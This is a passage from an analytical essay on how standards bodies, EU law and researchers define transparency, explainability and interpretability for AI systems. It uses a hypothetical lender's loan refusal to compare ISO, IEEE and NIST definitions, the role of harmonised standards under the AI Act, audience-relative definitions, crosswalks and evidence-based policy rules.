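| Model | Algorithm; settings for training | Functional correctness | Features extracted from the input data |
| Dataset | Data preparation; maintenance | Provenance; biases and limitations | Biases and limitations |

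Developers, social scientists and regulators can use this list without agreeing on what transparency is for. A developer looking for a fault and a regulator investigating discrimination may both want to know where the training data came from, and a shared heading helps them ask for the same document. Such headings might have prevented the confusion over "pre-training" at the Honolulu workshop.

The taxonomy helps the applicant less. They might learn that the network uses their district and that few people from that district were in the training data. But the contents list has no heading for the reasons behind an individual decision, so an applicant could receive every item in the taxonomy and still not know why the lender refused them. For that they would need an explanation in the sense of TS 6254, which is one reason it makes sense for the standards to separate transparency from explainability.

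The taxonomy is also modular, which suits systems that several companies build together. If a software company builds the lender's system around another organisation's general-purpose model, it can refer to that organisation's documentation for the model and write its own for the complete system. It can also leave out recommended uses of the model that are unrelated to lending.

CEN-CENELEC's text also gives organisations a lot of freedom to withhold information. Some items will not exist for a given system, and others, such as proprietary source code, may be confidential. An organisation can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of disclosing each item and choose an appropriate level of transparency. This flexibility is reasonable in a document meant for all AI systems. But if the lender left out the features its model uses, the taxonomy would help a regulator notice the omission, but it would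 not show that the lender had to disclose them.

### IEEE's scales and NIST's questions

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001-2021, has separate transparency scales for different stakeholder groups, such as users and accident investigators. According to Schneeberger and colleagues, its levels become increasingly sophisticated and complex, and the standard sets requirements without prescribing how to meet them.

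Separate scales prevent a supplier from using a good result for one group to hide a poor result for another. The lender's network might keep records detailed enough for an investigator to reconstruct every refusal, but give applicants only a form letter. It would then deserve a high level for investigators and a low one for applicants, and an average would be inaccurate for both. TS 6254 also requires an audience, but its definition only describes what that audience must be able to do and has no levels.

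NIST's AI Risk Management Framework gives each of the three disputed words a different role. Transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability can show how the system reached a decision, and interpretability can show why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. For the refused loan, transparency might show that an automated model rejected the application, explainability that the score of 54 was below 70, and interpretability that the lender doubted the applicant would repay because of their payment record. NIST's distinction between explainability and interpretability corresponds closely to Broniatowski's distinction between explanation and interpretation.

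These questions do not match ISO's usage. In ISO's 2022 vocabulary, explainability is meant to answer the question "Why?", which NIST assigns to interpretability. If the applicant asks why the lender refused them, the question would fall under explainability in ISO's terms and interpretability in NIST's.

| Document | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Appropriate information is available | The system can express important factors behind its results | No heading of its own |
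| Drafts quoted by Schneeberger and colleagues | Faithful and understandable information is available | Algorithms: the system correctly produces its reasons. Policy: people get useful information beyond the results | A stakeholder can easily comprehend the reasons |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Relevant stakeholders receive appropriate information | A given audience can comprehend the reasons | No entry of its own; same concept as explainability |
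| NIST framework | What happened | How the system reached the decision | Why, and what it means to the user |

The documents agree most about transparency, which they all connect with information about a system. They disagree about whether explainability and interpretability differ and, if so, which of them depends on who receives the explanation.

### What the standards mean in EU law

EU law can give a standard legal effect, which ISO cannot. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, to write standards that support a law. Once the Commission cites one of these harmonised standards in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) predicts that AI providers will rely heavily on such standards.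 If there were a harmonised standard for Article 13, providers would no longer have to work out alone what "interpret" means.

There is no sign that ISO/IEC 12792 has this status, although it is a European standard. CEN approved it in August 2025 without changing the text. The national standards bodies of 34 countries, including some outside the EU such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye, then had until May 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. This duty falls on the standards bodies and does not oblige any lender to use the taxonomy.

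In late 2026, *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, reported that the Commission had cited EN 18286:2026, on quality management, as the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. The Commission therefore cannot have cited 12792 earlier. Following EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system.

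A separate European project, EN 18229, was supposed to deal with transparency under the Act. Its plan has changed several times:

| Date | State of the project |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Comments close on a plan for Part 1 to cover logging, transparency and human oversight |
| March 2026 | Part 3 has the title "Transparency and human oversight" |
| May 2026 | Part 1, now on logging alone, goes out for formal comment |
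| August 2026 | A draft of Part 3 appears with the title "Human oversight" |

The first two rows come from records of the Serbian standards body ISS, *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025) and *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026). CEN's *prEN 18229-1* shows the change to Part 1 and lists it as not harmonised. The German standards body DIN (2026) published the draft of Part 3 and gave the public until 7 October to comment. So transparency disappeared from the title between March and August. It is unclear whether the transparency requirements are still in Part 3 or have moved to another document.

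According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because the harmonised standards were late. But the new dates, which begin in December 2027, apply whether or not the standards are ready. If there is no transparency standard by then, providers will have to interpret Article 13 themselves.

### Who can read the standards and who writes them

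The standards are also expensive to read. On the ISO website, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) costs 204 Swiss francs and the 45-page ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) costs 181. Free previews cover only the opening pages, so anyone who has not paid has to judge the remaining clauses by their headings. The preview of TS 6254 includes all the definitions but stops partway through the description of stakeholders, before the taxonomy of methods. The preview of 12792 stops before any of the four levels, and the preview of 22989 stops before the definition of explainability.

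Schneeberger and colleagues object that such prices create a barrier, especially for small AI developers. A large bank can easily afford the cost, but an applicant refused a loan is unlikely to spend 204 francs to find out whether a letter meets the standard the lender cites. Charging for a definition is particularly awkward when it is meant to help different groups understand each other.

They also argue that relying on standards shifts law-making power to private bodies, where large companies can lobby for definitions that suit them and the public has few means of democratic control. Few academics take part. The concern about the process is reasonable, but they don't show that a company shaped any particular definition. The committee may have dropped the word "correctly" from the definition of explainability because of lobbying, or because it could not agree on how to test for correctness.

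While negotiating the AI Act, the European Parliament tried to address the imbalance by calling for all relevant stakeholders to have a balanced say in developing standards. The concern remained in November 2026, when the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for greater transparency about how the standards bodies do this work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request used "transparency" in yet another sense, to mean the openness of the institutions that define the term.

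The main benefit of standards is legal certainty. An agreed list of documents or tests could save providers from guessing what a court might later require. Smaller companies may gain the most, since they can least afford legal advice on each undefined word. But they also have the most difficulty with the price and the time needed to join a committee.

A standard provides more certainty when someone can test compliance with it. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) acknowledges that AI is hard to standardise because mature, shared methods are still emerging and AI is often only one component of a larger system. It argues that reproducible technical checks and risk management can still give providers and assessors stable evidence. Germany's standardisation roadmap, which Schneeberger and colleagues describe, called for testable requirements for explanation methods, but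 also for more basic research on those methods.

Definitions alone do not provide such tests. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) cites research that still describes the lack of a definitive, operational definition as a significant challenge. TS 6254 comes closer by requiring an audience, but the word "comprehend" does not specify a test. A standard for loan refusal letters would have to specify, for example, that most applicants in a trial could identify a change that would have been enough for approval, and that the model would have accepted them after that change. The committee would then have to defend its choice of task and pass mark.

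For now, the argument for certainty depends largely on standards that do not exist yet. Using 12792 as a checklist already makes sense because it helps people ask for the same information, but following it does not give a lender any presumption of compliance with Article 13. Even a harmonised standard for that article would cover what the provider owes the lender, so the refused applicant could still argue that the letter failed to meet Article 86 or the GDPR.

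## Merging the definitions, or keeping several and mapping between them

A provider can follow its standard while the lender's letter still breaks the law, because the standard and the law protect different people. A single definition of interpretability would have to work for the standard, the law and the developer looking for a fault. Whether it succeeds depends on how it combines their demands.

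### Three demands and three lenders

Let D mean that a developer can trace the computation behind a decision. Let S mean that people affected by the decision do better on a test of their understanding after receiving an explanation of it, and let L mean that they can contest it. These definitions simplify what engineers, social scientists and lawyers want, but they are enough to show the problem.

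The table imagines three versions of the lender. Its entries are assumptions, not findings.

| Version of the lender | D: traceable | S: understanding improves | L: contestable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes its formula but sends no explanation | Yes | No | Yes, with an adviser's help |
| Uses a neural network and sends a plain counterfactual | No | Yes | No |
| Uses a neural network whose internals researchers have partly traced | Partly | No | No |

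The first row is based on the assumption that few applicants can use a formula, but that an adviser could redo the arithmetic and find a mistake. A court might still find the formula alone an inadequate explanation. In the second row, applicants learn that two fewer missed payments would have been enough, but not what other data the network used, so they cannot object to the use of that data. In the third row, nobody has turned the researchers' findings into a letter.

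If a definition required D, S and L together, none of the three lenders would pass. If it required at least one of them, the first two lenders would pass, as would the third if partial tracing counts. Of the eight possible combinations of these yes-or-no properties, one meets the strict definition and seven meet the permissive one, so an applicant who hears that a lender's system is "interpretable" in the permissive sense learns almost nothing.

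A lender that published its formula and sent a clear letter might satisfy all three demands of the strict definition. The definition would push lenders towards readable models, which Rudin would welcome. But it would also rule out every large language model, even for uses where nobody has a decision to contest.

Some published definitions come close to the strict version. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) defines explainability by whether a user can understand a model's decisions and its parts, and expects developers to show the user how the parameters contribute to a decision. A lender could do this for a model with three weights, but not for one with millions of parameters, however good the lender's letters were. The "global" definition of 2022 is closer to the permissive version because it allows approximations.

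The remaining option is to define "explainable" relative to an audience. "Explainable to the developer" would then mean D, "explainable to the applicant" would mean S, and "explainable for the purpose of an appeal" would mean L. The lender's published formula could be explainable to its developers but not to the applicants, without contradiction. But this produces several definitions with the same form, and anyone who uses the word still has to choose one.

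### Six roles around a loan

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) define interpretability relative to an audience. In their terms, an explanation is the information a system provides about the cause of an output, and an interpretation is the understanding someone gains from it. Interpretability is the degree to which a particular person or machine gains that information and can use it.

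They identified six roles by discussing scenarios that ranged from web advertising to bail hearings. One scenario was a loan application.

| Role | Who has it in the loan scenario | What they may want |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The lender's developers or an outside company | To improve the system |
| Operator | Customer-facing staff | To enter the right data and pass on useful information |
| Executor | Senior staff who decide how to act on the output | To make good decisions |
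| Decision-subject | The applicant | To challenge the decision or get a lower risk score |
| Data-subject | Earlier applicants whose data trained the system | To know how their data affect other people, or to have them deleted |
| Examiner | Financial regulators and ombudsmen | To audit or investigate the system |

The list includes people whom a simpler division into developers, users and regulators would miss. For example, data from someone who repaid a loan ten years ago may have helped train the network that refuses today's applicant. That person never sees the network's outputs, so a letter about one refusal is no use to them, but they may want to know whether deleting their data would change anything. Tomsett and colleagues point out that deletion would not change a neural network until somebody retrained it, but would immediately affect a system that compares each new case with stored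 ones.

Unlike applicants, examiners who investigate a refusal a year later also need the system to reproduce the explanation it would have given at the time. This could be expensive for a lender that updates its network continuously.

Assigning the roles is sometimes hard. In a medical scenario, Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the doctor or the patient was the executor, since the doctor recommends a treatment but the patient decides whether to have it. One person can also have several roles. Someone who plans a route on a phone is the operator, executor and decision-subject.

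Identifying the roles reveals conflicts between them but does not settle those conflicts. The applicant wants to know how to lower their risk score, while the lender may worry that applicants will game the system. Tomsett and colleagues expect the system's owners to decide how much each role gets to see. The lender could therefore make its system highly interpretable to its own staff, tell applicants very little, and still follow the scheme. IEEE's separate scales for different stakeholders would at least show the difference between staff and applicants.

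### A definition with blanks to fill in

Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, turned the same idea into a formula. They reviewed 229 papers from several disciplines and extracted the competing definitions. They then held a workshop where six philosophers and psychologists, who had submitted their own definitions beforehand, discussed the differences until they reached a consensus.

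Under the resulting definition, a system is explainable if some explainer can give an addressee information that lets them understand a particular aspect of the system in a particular context. The word "explainable" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the explainer, addressee, aspect and context. The table lists these for two people who might ask about the lender's neural network.

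| Blank | A refused applicant | A regulator's inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect | Why the network refused this application | Whether it treats districts differently |
| Addressee | This applicant, who has no technical training | An inspector who understands statistics |
| Context | Reading a letter at home before deciding whether to object | An audit with access to the lender's records |
| Explainer | The lender's customer adviser | The lender's developers |
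| Information | The data used, how they affected the result and a change that would have been enough | Refusal rates by district and the results of changing only the district |

The network could be explainable in one column and not the other. The inspector might find the statistics clear, although nobody at the lender could say why the network refused this particular person.

Specifying the "aspect" also separates requests that sound alike. Chazette and colleagues found calls in the literature for explanations of a system's reasoning, internal structure, intentions, behaviour, decisions, knowledge of its users or accuracy. If the lender asked a supplier for "an explainable model", the supplier could deliver a report on the model's accuracy and claim to have explained one aspect of it.

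The formula doesn't specify who chooses the addressee. A lender that wanted an easy test could name its loan officers as the addressees. A law could prevent this by making the affected person the addressee, as Article 86 of the AI Act does.

The definition also leaves open what counts as an explainer, since it requires only that a suitable one exist. If a highly skilled adviser could explain the refusal but the lender never employs one, it is unclear whether the system is explainable. If the adviser does explain it, the system counts as explainable because of the adviser's skill.

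The formula also does not specify how to test understanding. Chazette and colleagues suggest questionnaires and usability tests. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) compares such tests with school exams, but someone would still have to decide the syllabus, the questions and the pass mark. For the refused loan, an examiner might ask whether one fewer missed payment would have been enough. An applicant could correctly answer no without noticing that the lender had recorded three missed payments when there had been only one.

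### A stricter formula from 2026

*In Terms of Explainability*, by Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, is meant to fill some of these gaps for engineers who write system requirements. It compares four existing definitions, including the one by Chazette and colleagues, and proposes a combined one.

Small differences between the original definitions can change whether a decision counts as explainable. Suppose 100 refused applicants read the lender's letter, and 70 of them can then say what would have changed the result. Under Chazette and colleagues' definition, the refusal is explainable to those 70 and not to the other 30. An older definition by Köhl and colleagues requires that any representative of a target group understand, and assumes that representatives have the background knowledge typical of their group, so the lender could argue that the 30 were not typical. The combined definition only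 requires the information to contribute to understanding, so if 40 of the applicants could have answered correctly without the letter, the rise to 70 might be enough.

The combined definition adds the goal of the explanation, such as trust or satisfaction. It also allows one system to explain another. In the paper's example, a coffee machine fails to make a drink because it is cleaning itself, and a smart-home app later tells the owner why. The lender could likewise use a separate program to explain its network, and the definition would make clear which system a requirement applied to.

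The paper also restricts "explanation" to information that is provably correct and measurably helps the audience understand. A letter that gave missed payments as the reason when the network had used the applicant's district would no longer count as an explanation. This definition is stricter than ISO's specification, which accepts a justification that played no part in the decision.

But proving an explanation correct means deriving it from a correct description of the system. Leue and colleagues consider this achievable because they have in mind systems that engineers built from explicit models. A neural network that has learned its own rules does not come with such a description, so for networks the definition might exclude every explanation, much as requiring D would.

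The evidence for this proposal is thin. Its case study consists of two invented traffic scenarios, and the paper acknowledges that its choice of literature may be subjective. The proposal also uses the word "measurably" without specifying a measure. But it does show how close a formula with blanks can come to a requirement that an engineer could test.

### Glossaries and crosswalks

An organisation can avoid choosing between definitions by listing them all and labelling each with its field or source. For example, the explainability entry on arc42, a reference site on software quality, quotes Chazette and colleagues' formula, a Wikipedia definition of explainable AI and a blog's definitions of local and global explainability, with a source for each.

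A glossary like this is quick and easy to write, and it shows readers that the word has several meanings, but not which one to use. A supplier and a lender could both cite the arc42 entry and mean different things. The glossary also needs regular updates. The entry describes the AI Act as a proposal that will "probably" contain obligations to explain decisions, although the Act became law in 2024.

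Keeping separate, labelled definitions is most useful when they rest on incompatible assumptions. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) separates definitions of explanation by five philosophical traditions. Four of them treat explaining as pragmatic, meaning that its success depends on the people and the situation involved, but the fifth, causal realism, does not. Merging the five would therefore mean giving up one side's view of whether the listener matters.

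A crosswalk goes further than a glossary by showing which terms correspond. The one below lists the terms for the refused applicant in several documents.

| Document | Term | Does it always fit the applicant? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Affected person | Yes, if the decision used an AI system |
| GDPR | Data subject | Yes, because the lender processes their personal data |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | End user | Yes, in the specification's own loan example |
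| Tomsett and colleagues | Decision-subject | Yes |
| Chazette and colleagues | Addressee | Only if the explanation is for them |

The third column is needed because an editor might otherwise match the GDPR's "data subject" with the "data-subject" of Tomsett and colleagues. The GDPR's term covers anyone whose personal data an organisation processes, including the applicant, while Tomsett and colleagues mean only people whose data trained the system. A developer who assumed the terms were equivalent might send the applicant an account of the training data instead of the reasons for the refusal.

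*In Terms of Explainability* compares definitions that use the same symbol for different things, which can mislead readers. The letter E stands for the explainer in Chazette and colleagues' formula and for the explanation in the others.

A crosswalk has the advantage of leaving every original definition in force, so a lawyer can keep the wording of the GDPR and an engineer can keep the wording of a contract. But the work grows with the number of vocabularies. Eight disciplines with separate vocabularies would need 28 crosswalks, one for each pair, and a change to one vocabulary would affect seven of them. Mapping each vocabulary to a common reference would reduce the total to eight. But somebody would have to write that reference with enough distinctions to represent all eight vocabularies, and it would effectively be a shared taxonomy.

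Crosswalks fail when people read an approximate match as an exact one, and the risk grows when they combine several. "Interpretability" in NIST's framework partly matches "explainability" in ISO's vocabulary, which partly matches "meaningful information" in the GDPR. A lender that followed this chain might conclude that telling applicants what a decision means to them is enough, and leave out the explanation of the procedure that the Court of Justice requires.

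### A precedent from privacy law

Lawyers and computer scientists have already faced a similar problem with "privacy". American law protects students' records through the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which depends on whether information could identify a student. Computer scientists developed differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the published results of a calculation. In its standard form, it requires

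P(result from data with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result from data without the person)

for every possible set of results, and the same with the two datasets exchanged. The smaller the number ε, the less anyone can learn from the results about whether a particular student was in the data. FERPA contains nothing like this inequality, so a school could not easily tell whether using the method would satisfy the law.

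In *Bridging the Gap Between Computer Science and Legal Approaches to Privacy*, Nissim, Bembenek and colleagues (2018) connected a legal and a technical definition of privacy without changing either. They first argued that FERPA applies to statistics calculated with differential privacy. They then modelled the law's requirements as a game in which an adversary tries to learn protected information about a student, and proved that differential privacy meets the resulting requirement. Where the law was ambiguous, they chose a worst-case interpretation so that their result would hold under many reasonable readings.

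They claim only that differential privacy is sufficient to satisfy FERPA. Another method might also satisfy it, and the law does not have to adopt the mathematical definition. A lecture from OpenDP, a project on differential privacy, presents the approach as a general procedure: choose a legal concept, analyse it, model it mathematically, check the model against the legal analysis, and compare it with the technical definition. The lecture applies this procedure to "singling out", a concept in the GDPR, as well.

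This gives engineers something much stronger than a row in a crosswalk, because they can see exactly which interpretations of the law the proof covers. It also takes a lot of work. The paper by Nissim and colleagues has nine authors and more than ninety pages, and it covers only one law and one technique. Somebody would have to revise the argument if a court interpreted the law in a way it doesn't cover.

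Explanations are also harder to model than privacy. Choosing the worst case works for privacy because a method that meets a demanding interpretation also meets the milder ones. "Meaningful information" may have no single strictest interpretation. If one reading requires completeness and another requires brevity, sending the applicant the whole model may satisfy the first and violate the second.

Part of the problem could still be formalised. Let f be the lender's scoring function, a the refused application and b the same application with the changes the letter suggests. The letter's counterfactual is true if f(a) < 70 and f(b) ≥ 70. A letter suggesting two fewer missed payments passes this test because the score would rise from 54 to 70. A letter suggesting one fewer fails because the score would rise only to 62. A supplier could prove that its program never sends a false counterfactual,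 which would satisfy the law's accuracy requirement but not its clarity requirement.

### Replacing the word with the goal

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan went further and recommended discussing the goals behind interpretability, rather than interpretability itself, wherever possible. She argued that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can establish that a technical property captures what people mean by them. In her view, people usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. When they treat the lack of interpretability as the problem, they overlook solutions that don't involve interpreting anything.

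A regulator who suspects the lender's network of discriminating by district could submit the same applications twice, changing only the district, and compare the results. The regulator would learn what they needed to know without anyone having to explain the network or decide whether Lipton, Miller or ISO had the right definition.

Keeping this up takes work, because each goal needs its own test and somebody has to make sure no important goal is missing. The goals can also be ambiguous. A regulator and a statistician who agree to drop "interpretability" and talk about "bias" may still misunderstand each other.

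Some goals also require an explanation of the decision. For example, an applicant can't contest a refusal effectively without knowing the reasons for it. The most serious objection to relying on named goals comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument that people need interpretability when they cannot fully specify what they want. Doctors noticed the error in the pneumonia model because they could read how it treated asthma. A team that tested only its listed goals would probably not have checked whether asthma appeared to protect patients.

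Dropping the word altogether is also impractical for anyone who has to obey the AI Act, which requires providers to enable deployers to "interpret" a system's output. People who have not yet worked out their goals may also need a vague word to start talking, which is one use of a boundary object. Krishnan's advice is most useful later, when they have to write down what a system must do.

### Writing down what counts as evidence

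A policy can also state what a company must show to comply. In *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, presented at the FAccT conference in 2024, Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues tried to write such a policy. Their experiment tested whether people from policy and engineering could agree on explanation rules that were clearer and easier to enforce than the GDPR's.

The two leads were undergraduates in a ten-week summer programme. One studied sociology and wrote the policies, and the other studied computer science and tried to comply with them. A doctoral student and a professor advised each of them. After a week of background reading, the leads completed seven weekly rounds. In each, the policy lead drafted a rule, the engineering lead produced explanations and evidence for systems such as a breast cancer detector or a loan-default model, and the whole team discussed the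 result. To expose loopholes, the engineering lead often tried to satisfy the rule's wording with a deliberately bad model or explanation.

The early drafts were vague. One required developers to state the "confidence" of each output. The next draft changed this to "confidence scores", and the engineers asked whether this meant the model's own estimate, a figure from the explanation tool, the model's accuracy or something else. The policy lead replaced the term with "industry best practices", but the team dropped that phrase too because there was no agreed standard to refer to.

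Rules about form caused different problems. The policy lead limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type to keep them from being long and off-putting. The limit was easy to check, but it ruled out graphs and left the engineers too little room for what they thought people needed to know. After the team removed the limit, explanations became longer and easier to understand.

The weekly attempts to comply also revealed assumptions that neither side had stated. The engineers had been writing for regulators and loan officers until the policy team asked what a customer should hear about a refused loan. An early explanation of a heart disease prediction emphasised age and sex. The policy team preferred a later one that included cholesterol, because patients could do something about it. Until then, the engineers had not realised that the policy team expected explanations to help people improve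 their health.

The most important change came in the sixth week, when the team realised that its evidence did not show whether anyone understood the explanation. It had been accepting feature attributions, accuracy figures and documentation because they were easy to produce. It concluded that a company would often have to test the explanation on people. This is close to making S part of the rule, with the audience and purpose stated in advance.

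By the seventh week, the team had a draft it considered much better. It required one guide to help the tool's users interpret its output and another to help them explain their decisions to the people affected. It called those people "implicated" users, adding another name for the refused applicant. Implicated users would learn that someone had used AI, the tool's decision, which significant personal data it had used and how to report misuse. The draft did not require evidence that the explanations worked, although the team had recognised this need a week earlier.

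Nahar and colleagues are optimistic because two students with expert guidance could write reasonable rules in a few weeks. They do not recommend any single draft and treat their observations as hypotheses for further study. The experiment had one pair of leads, used public data and involved no finished product, so it doesn't show whether a company with something to hide could have evaded the rules.

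Specifying evidence has a clear advantage over defining the word, because the policy and engineering teams could recognise a bad explanation without agreeing on what made a good one, and a rule can build on such judgements. But it requires more maintenance than a glossary, because a company would need new tests whenever it changed the model, the letter or the audience. Companies could also write explanations only to pass the test. If the required test covered only what would have changed the result, the lender could write letters that taught applicants that answer and left out everything else.

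### The case for one taxonomy

All these alternatives leave people with more to learn and look up than a single taxonomy would. Researchers would benefit first from a single taxonomy, because they could find each other's work. To review user studies of explainability, Zhang and colleagues had to search eight databases with several variations of their keywords and adapt the queries to each database. Their search could still have missed studies that use the word "intelligibility" for the same subject.

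Training would also be easier, because a new employee at a regulator could learn one set of terms and use it to read an engineer's report, a psychologist's experiment and a supplier's contract. Nahar and colleagues' team took three or four weeks to produce drafts that met everyone's expectations, partly because of misunderstandings about terms such as "confidence" that an agreed vocabulary might have prevented.

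Comparable evidence may matter more than whether the definitions are merged or mapped. Zhang and colleagues describe studies that evaluate explanations by satisfaction, trust, the accuracy of people's mental models or their performance at a task. If one lender reports that applicants were satisfied with its explanation letters and another reports that applicants could predict its decisions, nobody can tell which letters were better. A shared taxonomy that gave these outcomes different names would at least keep both lenders from claiming the same success.

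Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, argue for one set of categories that describes both what an application needs and what a technique can supply. A buyer could then compare the two directly. They propose three dimensions:

| Dimension | Options | A question for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Introspective or post-hoc rationalisation | Does the explanation come from the process that made the decision? |
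| Depth | Attribute or model | Does it cover only how the system used the applicant's data, or also how training produced the system? |
| Scope | Justification or teaching | Does it concern this decision, or how the system behaves more generally? |

Different uses require different categories of explanation. Sheh and Monteath would accept a plausible post-hoc account for a service robot whose user is merely surprised by its behaviour, but would demand an introspective one for compliance with a law such as the GDPR. They also distinguish explanations that identify the attributes a system used from those that show how it used them. The lender's feature attribution would probably be the first kind, while the formula would be the second. A contract that specified "introspective, showing how the attributes were used" would leave a supplier much less freedom than one that specified "explainable".

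But the paper also illustrates how hard a shared taxonomy is to apply. When discussing compliance, Sheh and Monteath call "model" a scope and "justification" a depth, the reverse of their own definitions. They also classify questions about how far an attribute would have to change as "teaching", although a refused applicant who asks this wants to know about one decision. If the people who designed the categories can mix them up, a committee should test whether lawyers and engineers assign the same explanation to the same category before writing the categories into a contract.

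The best argument for a single taxonomy is enforceability. An auditor needs a fixed criterion to certify a system, and a regulator needs one to penalise a company. If several definitions are equally acceptable, the company can choose the one it already meets. Defining interpretability relative to an audience doesn't prevent this if the company chooses the audience, and a mapping between definitions might even help it find the most convenient one.

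Enforcement still requires a fixed choice for each duty, but the choice can differ between duties. A regulator could adopt one template with blanks for the audience, aspect, purpose and evidence, and fill it in separately for Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act. Explanations for the loan officer and the applicant would then have to pass different tests. Researchers and suppliers could use the same headings to search for and compare evidence. The lender could not choose a more convenient audience, because the regulator would already have named one.
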